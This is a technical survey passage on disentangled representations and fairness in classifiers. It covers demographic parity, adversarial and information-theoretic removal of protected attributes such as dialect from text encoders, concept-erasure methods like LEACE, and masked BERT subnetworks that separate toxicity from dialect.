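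Even a good classifier can be unfair when the target and the attribute are independent. The paper's example uses two yes-or-no factors, y and s, and an observation x that equals 1 only if both are 1. In a hiring version of this example, half of all applicants are qualified, half write in standard English, and the two are unrelated. A crude text reader marks a file only if the applicant is qualified and writes in standard English, and this mark is the classifier's only input.

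Everyone with a mark is qualified, and so are a third of those without one. Suppose the classifier recommends applicants at these same rates. Half of the applicants who write in standard English have a mark, so it recommends 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3 of them. It recommends only 1/3 of those who write in dialect, none of whom has a mark. The classifier violates demographic parity even though its probabilities are correct and qualification is unrelated to dialect.

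Better separation could not help in this example, because the mark does not distinguish qualified from unqualified applicants who write in dialect. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction that is both good and fair may be impossible in such cases. They expect separation to help when the observation contains both factors but mixes them. If one component then depends only on the target and another only on the attribute, the second is useless for the prediction and the best classifier can ignore it. If the vector still mixes the two, a classifier trained on limited data may fail to separate them.

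### Measuring unfairness across 12,600 models

The study measures how far the predictions for each group depart from the predictions for everyone:

unfairness = (1/|S|) Σ TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ|s))

Here ŷ is the prediction, the sum runs over the |S| values of the sensitive attribute, and TV is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The score is zero under demographic parity. In the hiring example, the overall recommendation rate is 1/2 and the group rates are 2/3 and 1/3. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 1/6, so the unfairness is about 0.17, even though the two group rates differ by 33 percentage points.

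The images showed simple shapes, toy objects and cars, and the researchers knew every factor behind them. For each model, they used every pair of factors as target and sensitive attribute and averaged the unfairness over the pairs. They trained more than 90,000 classifiers in total, each made of many small decision trees and trained on 10,000 labelled examples. On five of the seven datasets, unfairness reached 15 to 25 percent for some representations, although every target was independent of every attribute. Other representations of the same images gave much fairer predictions.

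The researchers then computed rank correlations, which measure whether models that rank higher on separation also rank lower on unfairness. Higher values on five of the six separation scores went with lower unfairness on all seven datasets. The link was strongest for the disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams, followed by the mutual information gap. The sixth score, Modularity, had no consistent relation to fairness.

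Better-separated representations also tended to give more accurate classifiers, which could explain part of their link to fairness. Since the target is independent of the attribute, a classifier that always predicts the target correctly satisfies demographic parity, so all the unfairness must come from errors. To correct for accuracy, the researchers subtracted from each model's scores the average scores of the five models closest to it in accuracy. The correlations became weaker but mostly remained. On SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, they disappeared for four of the six scores, including the one that had correlated most strongly overall, and on Shapes3D they disappeared for three.

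### From a correlation to advice

The correlations in the study overstate the case for training a disentangled encoder when a company wants fair decisions but cannot collect the sensitive attribute.

The main difficulty is choosing the encoder. All six separation scores need labels for the true factors, including the sensitive one, so a company without those labels cannot tell which of its encoders is well separated. If it had them, it could measure unfairness directly. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues therefore tried using accuracy instead. They repeatedly sampled a dataset, a random seed, a target and a sensitive attribute, and compared the most accurate classifier with a randomly chosen one. The most accurate classifier was also the fairer of the two in 84.2 percent of cases.

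A company could follow that rule, but the rule would work even if separation had no effect on fairness, because errors are the only source of unfairness in this set-up. In hiring, selecting for accuracy can make the outcome less fair if the groups have different shares of qualified applicants, because a perfectly accurate classifier then violates parity. The problem is worse for toxic tweets because the labels themselves are spuriously correlated with dialect, so a classifier that agrees better with them can be less fair.

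The correlation also depends on which models are in the pool, as the researchers caution. *α-TCVAE* (2024) found the same negative relation between separation and unfairness in a later group of image autoencoders, so the original result is less likely to be a fluke of the models chosen. But it also found that separation correlated with the diversity of the images a model could generate, which makes diversity another possible cause. The NeurIPS meta-review of the fairness study (2019) was similarly modest, calling the finding important because it motivates further research on disentanglement.

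### Choosing after training which attributes to drop

Fairness work often has something that the theorem asks for, namely labels for the sensitive attributes, at least in the training data. Creager and colleagues used such labels to train their "flexibly fair" autoencoder, whose reserved components a user can delete after training or replace with noise. If a is the list of attributes, b the components reserved for them and z the rest of the vector, training maximizes:

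E[log p(x|z,b) + α log p(a|b)] − γ · KL(q(z,b) ‖ q(z) Π q(bⱼ)) − KL(q(z,b|x) ‖ p(z,b))

The first term rewards reconstruction, and the last is the usual penalty for departing from a fixed prior. The weight α sets the reward for predicting the attributes, and γ sets the penalty for dependence between the parts of the vector. The researchers estimate that dependence by training a second classifier to distinguish real vectors from shuffled ones, whose parts come from different records. If a strong classifier can do no better than chance, the parts are independent.

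The first test used pictures of shapes in which shape and horizontal position were correlated. The classifier had to predict the position without treating the shapes differently. For comparison, the researchers trained two autoencoders without attribute labels and one with labels but no penalty for dependence. Deleting the dimension that correlated most with shape from these models lowered the gap in positive predictions between the groups by no more than about 0.05. Neither the labels nor the penalty was enough alone, but the flexibly fair autoencoder, which combines them, almost eliminated the gap with little loss of accuracy.

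Results on real data were less clear. In a dataset of 1,994 neighbourhoods, the target was violent crime, and the sensitive attributes included the share of Black residents and the share of people who spoke English poorly. The flexibly fair autoencoder was generally more accurate than the alternatives at a given level of fairness, but not for every combination of attributes. On more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with heavy makeup as the target, neither this autoencoder nor its competitor was consistently better, and for some subgroups the autoencoder produced no solution with a small gap. Classifiers that used the encoder's means instead of noisy samples were more accurate but much less fair. This fits the earlier finding that separation in the samples need not carry over to the means.

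### Auditing indirect influence

Marx and colleagues' audit needs a code x′ that describes a record without revealing the attribute p. To learn it, they train the encoder against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict p from x′. Training rewards the encoder for a good reconstruction and for the adversary's errors. They then treat the decoder and the model under audit as one model with inputs p and x′, and measure how much p influences its output with SHAP, a standard tool. SHAP averages how much the output changes when a feature is added to different subsets of the other features.

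The researchers tried the audit on a classifier that used 1994 US census records to predict, with 84.9 percent accuracy, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex had little influence in a direct audit but substantially more in the disentangled audit. The additional influence must have reached the classifier through other columns.

The method includes a quality check called the disentanglement error, which is the adversary's average squared error divided by the variance of the attribute. A value of 1 means that the adversary does no better than guessing the average, and a lower value means that x′ still leaks information about the attribute. In the census data, the error was further from 1 for some rare values, so the audit may have missed part of their influence. The method had more trouble with images. In an audit of a classifier that recognized hearts, it correctly ranked shape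 as the most influential factor but gave it implausibly little influence, probably because the classifier reacted to flaws in the rebuilt pictures. The sentence decoders that changed a griddle into a corkscrew would cause the same problem in an audit of a text classifier.

A large indirect influence also does not prove discrimination. If most applicants with engine experience are men, changing gender in the representation also changes the experience that the decoder writes into the record. A garage that hires for experience would then appear to be influenced by gender. The audit measures the size of this effect, but someone still has to judge whether experience is a legitimate reason for the decision.

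### When the factors are correlated

This evidence comes from images and tabular data. In most of the image datasets, the factors are known and independent by design, so that, for example, as many large objects as small ones are seen from the left. Text is different because people who write in a certain dialect also tend to write about certain places, jobs and events.

Suppose z₁ is again the strength of a dialect, this time a rural one, z₂ is how much a text is about farming, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The rotated numbers u and v now have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, but their covariance is still zero. Rescaled to a variance of 1, they are independent standard normals, which match the usual prior of a variational autoencoder. Dialect and farming do not match it, because they are correlated. When the factors are independent, the data support the true pair and the mixtures equally,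 but here they support the mixtures more.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives a general proof that a model can match the distribution of the data only with an entangled representation if three conditions hold: the true factors are correlated, the model's prior treats its dimensions as independent, and a smooth one-to-one map connects the factors to those dimensions. For example, a separated model with an independent prior would have to generate texts in strong dialect about city banking at the rate set by its prior, even though the data contain hardly any such texts.

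They confirmed the effect by training 4,260 models on images with artificial correlations between two factors. The table gives their entanglement score for the correlated pair, averaged over models trained without labels. A higher score means the two factors are harder to separate.

| Dataset and correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
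| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

On Shapes3D, the typical score for uncorrelated pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09. In strongly correlated data, one latent dimension typically followed the shared trend of the two factors and another followed deviations from it, as u and v do. Unfairness also rose with the correlation when one factor of the pair was the target and the other was the sensitive attribute. The problem did not show up in separation scores averaged over all factors.

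Correlation also makes the two senses of "disentangled" conflict. If dialect and farming each have their own component, a probe can still predict 64 percent of the variance in dialect (0.8²) from the farming component after the dialect component is deleted. To make the remainder independent of dialect, as Creager and colleagues and Marx and colleagues require, an encoder has to replace z₂ with z₂ − 0.8z₁, the part of farming that dialect does not predict, which has only 36 percent of the original variance. Whatever the training method, an inspector has to choose between a topic component that still reveals dialect and one that has lost most of the topic's variance.

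A little supervision helped recover the true factors. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two entangled dimensions and replaced them with a linear prediction of the two factors. With 100 labels, the score for the strongly correlated Shapes3D pair improved from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better and often gave perfect separation.

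Both remedies are harder to apply to text. The linear correction can fail for factors without a natural order, such as dialect and topic. The pairs came from image collections that contain every combination of factors, so the researchers could look up the same object at a slightly different size. For text, somebody would have to rewrite a sentence in another dialect without changing its content or tone. Träuble and colleagues note that for attributes such as a person's sex or race, changing one attribute alone may be impossible.

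Even checking the result is difficult. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) warns that it is unclear which separation scores, if any, remain useful on correlated data. Its experiments therefore train on correlated images but compute the scores on a complete set in which the factors are independent, and no such set exists for real job applications.

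## Training a text encoder to forget a protected attribute

Separating every factor of a text takes guidance that real collections of text rarely offer, but removing a single attribute takes only labels for that attribute during training. Most fairness research on text classifiers therefore aims at the narrower kind of disentanglement, a vector that carries no information about, say, the writer's race. The methods that train the encoder for this purpose share one form of loss:

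loss = task error + λ · penalty

The task error is usually cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier gives the correct labels a high probability. The penalty measures how much the vector reveals about the attribute, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the task error.

### Fooling an adversary

In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, predicts the attribute from the vector while the encoder is still learning. The penalty is the negative of the adversary's cross-entropy, so it falls as the adversary's predictions get worse.

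A gradient reversal layer lets all the parts train together. Networks normally learn by passing a gradient backwards from the output. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction of change that would increase the error, and training moves the weight the other way. The reversal layer, placed between the encoder and the adversary, passes the vector forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Training therefore adjusts the adversary to predict race better and the encoder to make those predictions worse.

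Elazar and Goldberg tested this on tweets with an LSTM encoder. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and user names first. The race labels came from DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets whose creators inferred race from the author's location and choice of words. "Race" in these experiments therefore means whether a tweet resembles African American English or Standard American English, and a Black author who tweets in standard English may well count as white. The gender and age labels came from PAN16, a separate collection of tweets by 436 people. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the groups within each task label, so the attribute could not help with the task and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

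After training, they froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture as the adversary. In one run on sentiment, the adversary's accuracy on race had fallen to 49.0 percent, but the fresh probe reached 56.0 percent on the same tweets and 59.7 percent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Leakage in the table is the accuracy of such probes.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Leakage, no adversary | Leakage, with adversary |
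|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary's failure shows only that this particular network cannot predict the protected attribute from the current vectors. Suppose it predicts African American English when one coordinate is high. The encoder can make that prediction fail by flipping the coordinate's sign, but this preserves all the information, so a new classifier trained on the changed vectors can still recover the attribute.

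Elazar and Goldberg found that probes could recover the attributes even from the tweets the encoder was trained on, so the leakage was not just a failure to generalize to new tweets. Rare words may be part of the cause, because training adjusts their vectors less often. The tweets that the probes consistently classified correctly contained less frequent words than the tweets on which they could only guess. Strengthening the adversary did not reliably remove the leakage. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the leakage of race from sentiment vectors to 54.8 percent, but with ten the classifier could not learn its task.

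In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned the earlier probe results. They repeated the experiments on age and gender, then applied the trained probes to texts from other sources. On new authors from PAN16, the probes still beat chance after adversarial training, with 53.5 percent for age and 53.7 percent for gender. On hotel reviews, social media posts, blogs and a new sample of Twitter users, they did no better than chance, with the one clear exception of age in blogs, at 55.1 percent. Probes on encoders trained without an adversary also failed to transfer, so the researchers concluded that the original probes had relied on patterns specific to one sample.

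This is a good reason to test leakage on new sources, but it doesn't show that the encoders removed the protected attribute. A probe trained on PAN16 may fail on hotel reviews even though one trained on hotel reviews would succeed. The follow-up also left out race, where leakage had been strongest and where the labels depend on the words in the tweets.

### Penalties that replace the adversary

Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, traced the weakness of adversarial training to the quantity it controls. The mutual information I(z;s) between a vector z and an attribute s is zero exactly when the two are independent. If H(s) is the uncertainty about s before anyone sees z, and CE is the adversary's cross-entropy, then

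I(z;s) ≥ H(s) − CE

With two equally common groups, H(s) is 1 bit. An adversary that always assigns each group a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so the inequality gives a lower bound of only zero on the mutual information. Adversarial training reduces this lower bound but doesn't set an upper bound.

The adversarial penalty also has no lower bound, because cross-entropy can grow without limit. An encoder can keep reducing its loss by making the adversary more confidently wrong, and at a high λ this outweighs the task loss. In experiments on DIAL tweets, training broke down this way when λ was above 5.

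Colombo and colleagues therefore derived an upper bound on the mutual information and used it as the penalty. This reduced race leakage to chance but lowered task accuracy by 5 percent. The bound contains a ratio of probability densities that another network has to estimate, and using an estimated ratio can push the result below the true mutual information. The additional network also needs several updates for every update of the encoder.

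The next method did without the extra network. In *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity*, Colombo, Staerman and colleagues (2022) compared the two groups' vectors directly. If the vectors of both groups have the same distribution, they contain no information about group membership. One of their penalties, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares pairs of vectors:

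penalty = E[k(z₀,z₀′)] + E[k(z₁,z₁′)] − 2E[k(z₀,z₁)]

Here z₀ and z₀′ come from one group and z₁ and z₁′ from the other. The function k is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The penalty is large when vectors lie closer to their own group than to the other, and zero when the distributions match. Another penalty, the Sinkhorn divergence, approximates how far one group's vectors would have to move to match the other's distribution.

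The best choice depended on the encoder. An optimal transport distance that treats each group as a Gaussian worked very well for a small recurrent network trained from scratch, bringing race leakage on the mention task to 50.0 percent with no loss of accuracy. Gaussian-based measures were less dependable on BERT, where two of them cut sentiment accuracy below 60 percent. This may be because they use only the mean and variance of each coordinate, which describe BERT's vectors poorly.

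The earlier methods removed little information about race from BERT's sentiment vectors. Without a penalty, a probe recovered race with 76.7 percent accuracy. The adversary lowered this to 72.3 percent and the mutual-information penalty to 70.3 percent, whereas the Sinkhorn divergence lowered it to 54.3 percent. A company that fine-tunes a pretrained model would learn little from a leakage score measured on a small network.

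### What independence guarantees, and what it costs

If the penalty does reach its goal and z is independent of s, demographic parity follows in a few lines. Let d be any rule that turns the vector into a decision, and let A be the set of vectors for which the decision is positive. Then

P(d(z) = 1 | s = 0) = P(z ∈ A | s = 0) = P(z ∈ A) = P(z ∈ A | s = 1) = P(d(z) = 1 | s = 1)

The two middle steps use independence. The proof assumes nothing about d, so the guarantee covers any classifier later built on the vectors alone, as long as the population stays the same.

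A similar argument limits the gap in acceptance rates that a small leak allows. Suppose a classifier accepts 62 percent of one group and 50 percent of an equally large second group. A probe that guesses the first group for every acceptance and the second for every rejection is right in (62 + 50) / 2 = 56 percent of cases. In general, a gap of g between the acceptance rates gives a probe with an accuracy of (1 + g) / 2. If the best possible probe reaches 56 percent, no classifier on these vectors can have a gap of more than 12 percentage points. A weak probe that scores 56 percent does not guarantee this limit, because a stronger probe might score higher, which would allow a larger gap.

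Independence limits accuracy when the label and the attribute are correlated. Elazar and Goldberg simulated this correlation with skewed datasets in which, for example, 80 percent of positive tweets come from one group and 80 percent of negative tweets come from the other. With 100 tweets per group, one group has 80 positive tweets and the other has 20. As in the hiring example with 60 and 30 qualified applicants, parity forces at least as many errors as the difference between the groups' positive counts, here 60 errors in 200 tweets. No classifier can therefore exceed 70 percent accuracy if it uses a vector that is independent of the group.

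In the skewed experiment on sentiment and race, accuracy without an adversary was 79.5 percent, compared with 67.4 percent on the balanced data, presumably because the skew made dialect useful for predicting sentiment. Training against five adversaries lowered leakage from 73.5 to 58.6 percent and accuracy to 71.5 percent. Losing some of that accuracy may be acceptable if the skew comes from how the data were collected, but if the groups really differ in how often they have each label, the method sacrifices correct predictions for parity.

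### Conditioning on the label

Penalizing the mutual information I(z;s) during training also removes information that the attribute and the label share, which the classifier needs. Colombo and colleagues (2023) address this problem by instead penalizing I(z;s|y), the information that the vector carries about the attribute among texts with the same label y.

The new penalty corresponds to a different fairness standard, equalized odds. If z is independent of s within each label, the proof above works separately for y = 0 and y = 1, so any decision based on z satisfies this standard. In the skewed example, a vector that holds only the correct label meets the condition and allows 100 percent accuracy. The resulting predictions are positive for 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. A probe can also guess the group from the vector with 80 percent accuracy, so an auditor who looked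 only at overall leakage would wrongly suspect that the removal had failed.

Conditioning on the labels also assumes that they are correct. If toxicity labels are biased against African American English, a classifier that copies them exactly still satisfies equalized odds.

Colombo and colleagues estimated the conditional information with a contrastive penalty, which pulls together the vectors of texts with the same label but different attributes and pushes apart the vectors of texts with different labels. The penalty requires no extra network. The researchers trained more than 2,000 networks to compare the variants. The table shows results for fine-tuned BERT on DIAL. The last row comes from the 2023 paper and the others from the 2022 paper. Each row shows results for one setting of λ that they selected.

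| Penalty | Mention accuracy | Race leakage (mention) | Sentiment accuracy | Race leakage (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 79.1 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Adversary | 82.2 | 75.3 | 74.9 | 72.3 |
| Mutual information | 74.9 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 70.3 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 78.4 | 52.3 | 73.8 | 54.3 |
| Conditional mutual information | 81.6 | 52.0 | 73.5 | 58.3 |

On the mention task, the conditional penalty removed nearly all the leakage and lowered accuracy by about one point. Accuracy without a penalty was 82.7 percent in the 2023 paper. The conditional penalty also reduced the average gap between the groups' true positive rates from 41.6 to 6.1 points. On sentiment, it reduced the gap from 44.5 to 18.9 points, which is still large. The Sinkhorn divergence did slightly better than the conditional penalty on sentiment, in both accuracy and leakage.

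The researchers also used Trustpilot reviews to predict ratings on a five-point scale, with the reviewer's age and gender as the attributes. Removal was easy, since the probe reached only 53.8 percent even without a penalty. With gender as the attribute, rating accuracy rose slightly, from 74.9 to 76.2 percent, so removing an attribute that distracts from the task need not reduce accuracy.

The DIAL results are a weak test of the reasoning behind the method. If the 2023 experiments kept Elazar and Goldberg's balanced design, race and label are independent, so the ordinary penalty has no information shared between them to remove. I(z;s|y) then equals I(z,y;s), which is at least as large as I(z;s), so the conditional target is the stricter one. The contrastive penalty also separates texts by label, which helps the classifier directly and may explain part of the penalty's advantage.

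### Erasing directions from finished vectors

All these methods retrain the encoder. Linear erasure instead edits the vectors of a finished encoder. In 2020, a group that included Elazar and Goldberg introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and then flattens the vectors along the direction that the classifier uses. If the weights of the classifier are w, each vector x becomes

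x − w(w·x) / ‖w‖²

The classifier then gives every text the same score. Another direction may still encode the attribute, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeats the procedure until linear classifiers can no longer predict it.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces this loop with a formula. It rests on a theorem that a linear classifier can learn nothing about an attribute if and only if every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because training uses a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, so a classifier's average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. For a linear classifier, that average score is the score of the group's average vector. If every group has the same average vector, the classifier can't achieve a lower loss than by giving everyone the same score.

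With μ as the average vector, the erased vector is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The matrix W rescales the centred vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects them onto the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the group averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. For an attribute with two groups, this removes one direction.

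"Perfect linear erasure" guarantees only that the groups' average scores are equal, and this equality is exact only on the data used to compute the formula. Employers usually apply a threshold, and equal averages do not ensure demographic parity in who passes it. Suppose that four applicants from one group all score 0 and four from another score −3, 1, 1 and 1. Both groups average 0, but an employer who invites everyone above 0.5 invites nobody from the first group and three applicants from the second.

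Linear erasure faces the same conflict with correlated labels. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when label and attribute are correlated, a vector that keeps a linear signal about the label cannot hide the attribute from linear readers both overall and within each label. In the skewed tweets, suppose a sentiment score averages 1 for positive tweets and 0 for negative ones in both groups. The group with 80 percent positive tweets then averages 0.8 and the other averages 0.2, but overall erasure requires equal averages. Lowering the first group's scores by 0.6 makes both averages 0.2, but tweets of the same sentiment now score differently depending on the group. The first group's positive tweets average 0.4, which is closer to the other group's negative tweets at 0 than to its positive tweets at 1.

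He and colleagues tested the theory on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The label was a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an ordinary leakage test did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. Their variant of LEACE equalizes the averages within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. It deliberately leaves the overall correlation in place, as the 2023 penalty does.

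### Nonlinear readers and the limits of erasure

A nonlinear model can sometimes recover the protected attribute even when both groups have the same average vector. Suppose one coordinate is −1 for half of the first group, +1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in the second group. Both groups average 0 on that coordinate, but its square is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Language models and many classifiers built on them are nonlinear, so this is a practical weakness of methods that only equalize the averages.

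Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried several kinds of nonlinear probe on vectors after erasure and reported the best score. Their comparison included INLP and other researchers' methods designed to resist nonlinear probes. On fine-tuned BERT, even after the best earlier method, probes still predicted race 12 and 13 points above chance in the two DIAL tasks, and gender 14 points above chance in Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with 28 professions.

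Their own method, Obliviator, searches for any smooth function of the vector that correlates with the attribute and alters the vectors in small steps until none remains. It brought the probes' accuracy close to chance in all three cases. On the DIAL tasks, it reduced task accuracy only slightly when the task labels were available, but more when they were not. The loss also varied between language models. Some earlier methods removed nearly all the information about professions from GPT-2 vectors, while Obliviator removed gender from the vectors of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with only a mild loss. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned rather than a necessary link between gender and profession. However, if men and women in the data have different professions, parity still forces a minimum number of errors that even a better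 model cannot avoid.

Other recent work tries to combine strong erasure with guarantees. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, and control how much it removes by choosing how many dimensions to keep. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), practitioners must choose between linear erasure, which is provable but incomplete, and nonlinear erasure, which is stronger but lacks theoretical support. The paper proposes an autoencoder with guarantees for nonlinear erasure, but these guarantees hold for a whole population under stated conditions, and a developer has only a sample.

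Perfect erasure has a limit that no method can beat. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if z is computed from the original representation x and is independent of the attribute s, then

I(z;x) = I(z;x|s) ≤ H(x|s)

After erasure, the vector can hold no more information about the text x than the uncertainty about x that remains once the attribute is known. Take eight equally likely texts, four by men and four by women. Identifying one of them takes 3 bits, of which 1 bit gives the writer's gender, so at most 2 bits can survive. An eraser can reach this limit by pairing each man's text with a woman's and recording only the pair. Any such pairing makes the vector independent of gender, but the employer loses nothing relevant only if the paired texts match in everything that matters for the job. Pairing a mechanic's text with a baker's would make the vector useless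 for hiring.

### What an inspector can do with an erased vector

When removal succeeds, an employer can show that the classifier's input carries no usable information about gender. But an inspector then has no gender component to read or vary, and the main evidence of removal is a probe that predicts gender at close to chance.

Erasing an attribute from finished vectors gives an inspector more evidence than adversarial training does, because the original vectors still exist. The inspector can examine the small difference between x and r(x), and run the classifier on both to see which decisions change. *LEACE* measures how much language models rely on part-of-speech information by erasing it at every layer, and researchers have similarly edited race and gender directions in large models that screen applicants.

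But such a comparison is hard to interpret when the attribute and the label are correlated. In the skewed tweets, the direction that LEACE removes for race also contains part of the sentiment signal. A classifier that ignored dialect and relied only on sentiment could therefore change its decisions after erasure, and an inspector might mistake this for reliance on race.

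## Masks over BERT that separate toxicity from dialect

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate a tweet's toxicity and dialect into two vectors instead of erasing the protected attribute. They didn't retrain BERT, but switched off different parts of it to produce each vector. The method learns from judgements about which texts resemble each other, an idea two of the researchers had already tried on medical papers.

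### Separate vectors for patients, treatments and outcomes

Medical reviewers describe a clinical trial by its population (the patients), its interventions (the treatments) and its outcomes. An ordinary vector for a trial's abstract mixes the three, so two vectors may be similar because the trials had similar patients or because they tested the same drug. In *Learning Disentangled Representations of Texts with Application to Biomedical Abstracts*, Jain, Banner and colleagues (2018) trained three encoders that share their lowest layers, each of which turns the abstract into a vector for one aspect.

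Each training example is a triplet of texts, d, s and o, in which d is more similar to s than to o in one respect. Jain and colleagues built the triplets from 41,000 abstracts in the database of Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Cochrane's reviewers had written short summaries of each trial's population, interventions and outcomes. Trials in the same review usually address the same question, so the researchers treated their populations as similar.

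In one triplet for the population encoder, d is the abstract of a trial that gave the drug desmopressin to adolescents who wet the bed. The similar text s is the population summary of another bedwetting trial. The dissimilar text o joins the population summary of an asthma trial to the treatment and outcome summaries of the second bedwetting trial. So o matches d in drug and outcome but not in patients. The encoder can place d nearer to s than to o only if its vectors reflect the patients.

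The triplet loss turns this requirement into a number:

loss = max(0, 1 − sim(d,s) + sim(d,o))

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the abstract has a similarity of 0.6 to the right summary and 0.5 to the wrong one. The loss is 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9, so training adjusts the encoder. Once the similarities reach 0.9 and −0.2, the sum is −0.1, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer changes the encoder. The 1 in the formula is the margin, the amount by which the similarity to the right summary must exceed the similarity to the wrong one for the loss to be zero.

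Jain and colleagues tested whether trials from the same review ended up close together. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a trial from the same review lies nearer than one from a different review. Guessing gives 0.5. The three vectors joined together averaged 0.91, compared with 0.87 for a single-vector encoder trained with the same kind of loss.

A test on 50 abstracts about hip replacement showed that giving each aspect its own encoder had not kept each aspect's information in its own vector. In some of these trials the operation was the treatment, and in others the patients had already had it. The intervention vectors grouped the first kind of trial well (0.91) but not the second (0.46), and the population vectors did somewhat better on the second (0.68). But the outcome vectors also grouped the first kind well (0.89), perhaps because such trials measure similar results.

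Separation was much harder when the attributes were correlated. In a mixture of hotel and restaurant reviews, where the type of business was unrelated to the rating, the sentiment vector scored 0.92 on sentiment and 0.51 on the type of business. In beer reviews, people who like the taste usually like the aroma too, and the taste vector predicted agreement about aroma slightly better (0.94) than the aroma vector did (0.93). Among reviews that rated palate and taste differently, the taste vector scored only 0.52 on taste. Toxicity labels and dialect are also correlated, so tweets pose the same difficulty.

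### Two subnetworks inside BERT

Researchers at Google trained BERT by hiding some of the words in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. The base version has 12 Transformer layers and about 110 million weights. Developers usually fine-tune it, which means that they adjust all these weights for a new task. Zhang and colleagues left every weight as it was and learned only masks, which are grids of ones and zeros. (These masks are unrelated to the hidden words in BERT's own training.)

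A layer multiplies its input h, a list of activations, by a matrix of weights W. The researchers tried two ways of applying a mask M:

- masked weights: h′ = h(W ∘ M)
- masked activations: h′ = (h ∘ M)W

The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry, so a zero in the mask removes the corresponding weight or activation. For example, if h = (2, 3) and W has rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 2), the output without a mask is (3.5, 4). A weight mask that removes only the −1 gives (3.5, 6), whereas an activation mask that removes the 3 gives (2, −2). Weight masks allow much finer choices, because a 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights but only 768 inputs.

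Toxicity and dialect each have their own masks in the last six layers of BERT. A tweet goes through the model once with the toxicity masks, which produces a toxicity vector, and once with the dialect masks, which produces a dialect vector. The masks thus select two subnetworks of the same model, which share the six lower, unmasked layers.

The triplets for tweets do two jobs at once. Tweets x₀ and x₁ have the same toxicity but different dialects, while x₀ and x₂ have the same dialect but different toxicity. For the toxicity vectors z, the loss is

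T_tox = max(0, ‖z₀ − z₁‖ − ‖z₀ − z₂‖ + 2)

This version uses distances instead of similarities, and the margin is 2. Suppose x₀ is an insult in African American English, x₁ an insult in standard English and x₂ a friendly greeting in African American English. If x₀ is 3 away from x₁ and 4 away from x₂, the loss is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. At distances of 2 and 5, the loss is zero. For the dialect vectors, x₁ and x₂ swap places in the formula, so the greeting has to be closer to x₀ than the other insult is.

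The full loss is

L = λ₁ · ½(T_tox + T_dia) + λ₂ · ½(C_tox + C_dia) + λ₃ · O

C_tox and C_dia are the cross-entropies of two classifiers. One predicts toxicity from the toxicity vector, and the other predicts dialect from the dialect vector. The researchers include these two terms only when they have class labels. The overlap penalty O counts the positions where both masks have a one and averages the count over the layers. The three values of λ set the weight of each part.

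The overlap penalty discourages the subnetworks from sharing weights, but separate weights can still compute the same property from the same input. Naowarat and colleagues found that BERT stores gender in more than one place. Only the triplets directly penalize a toxicity vector for reflecting dialect.

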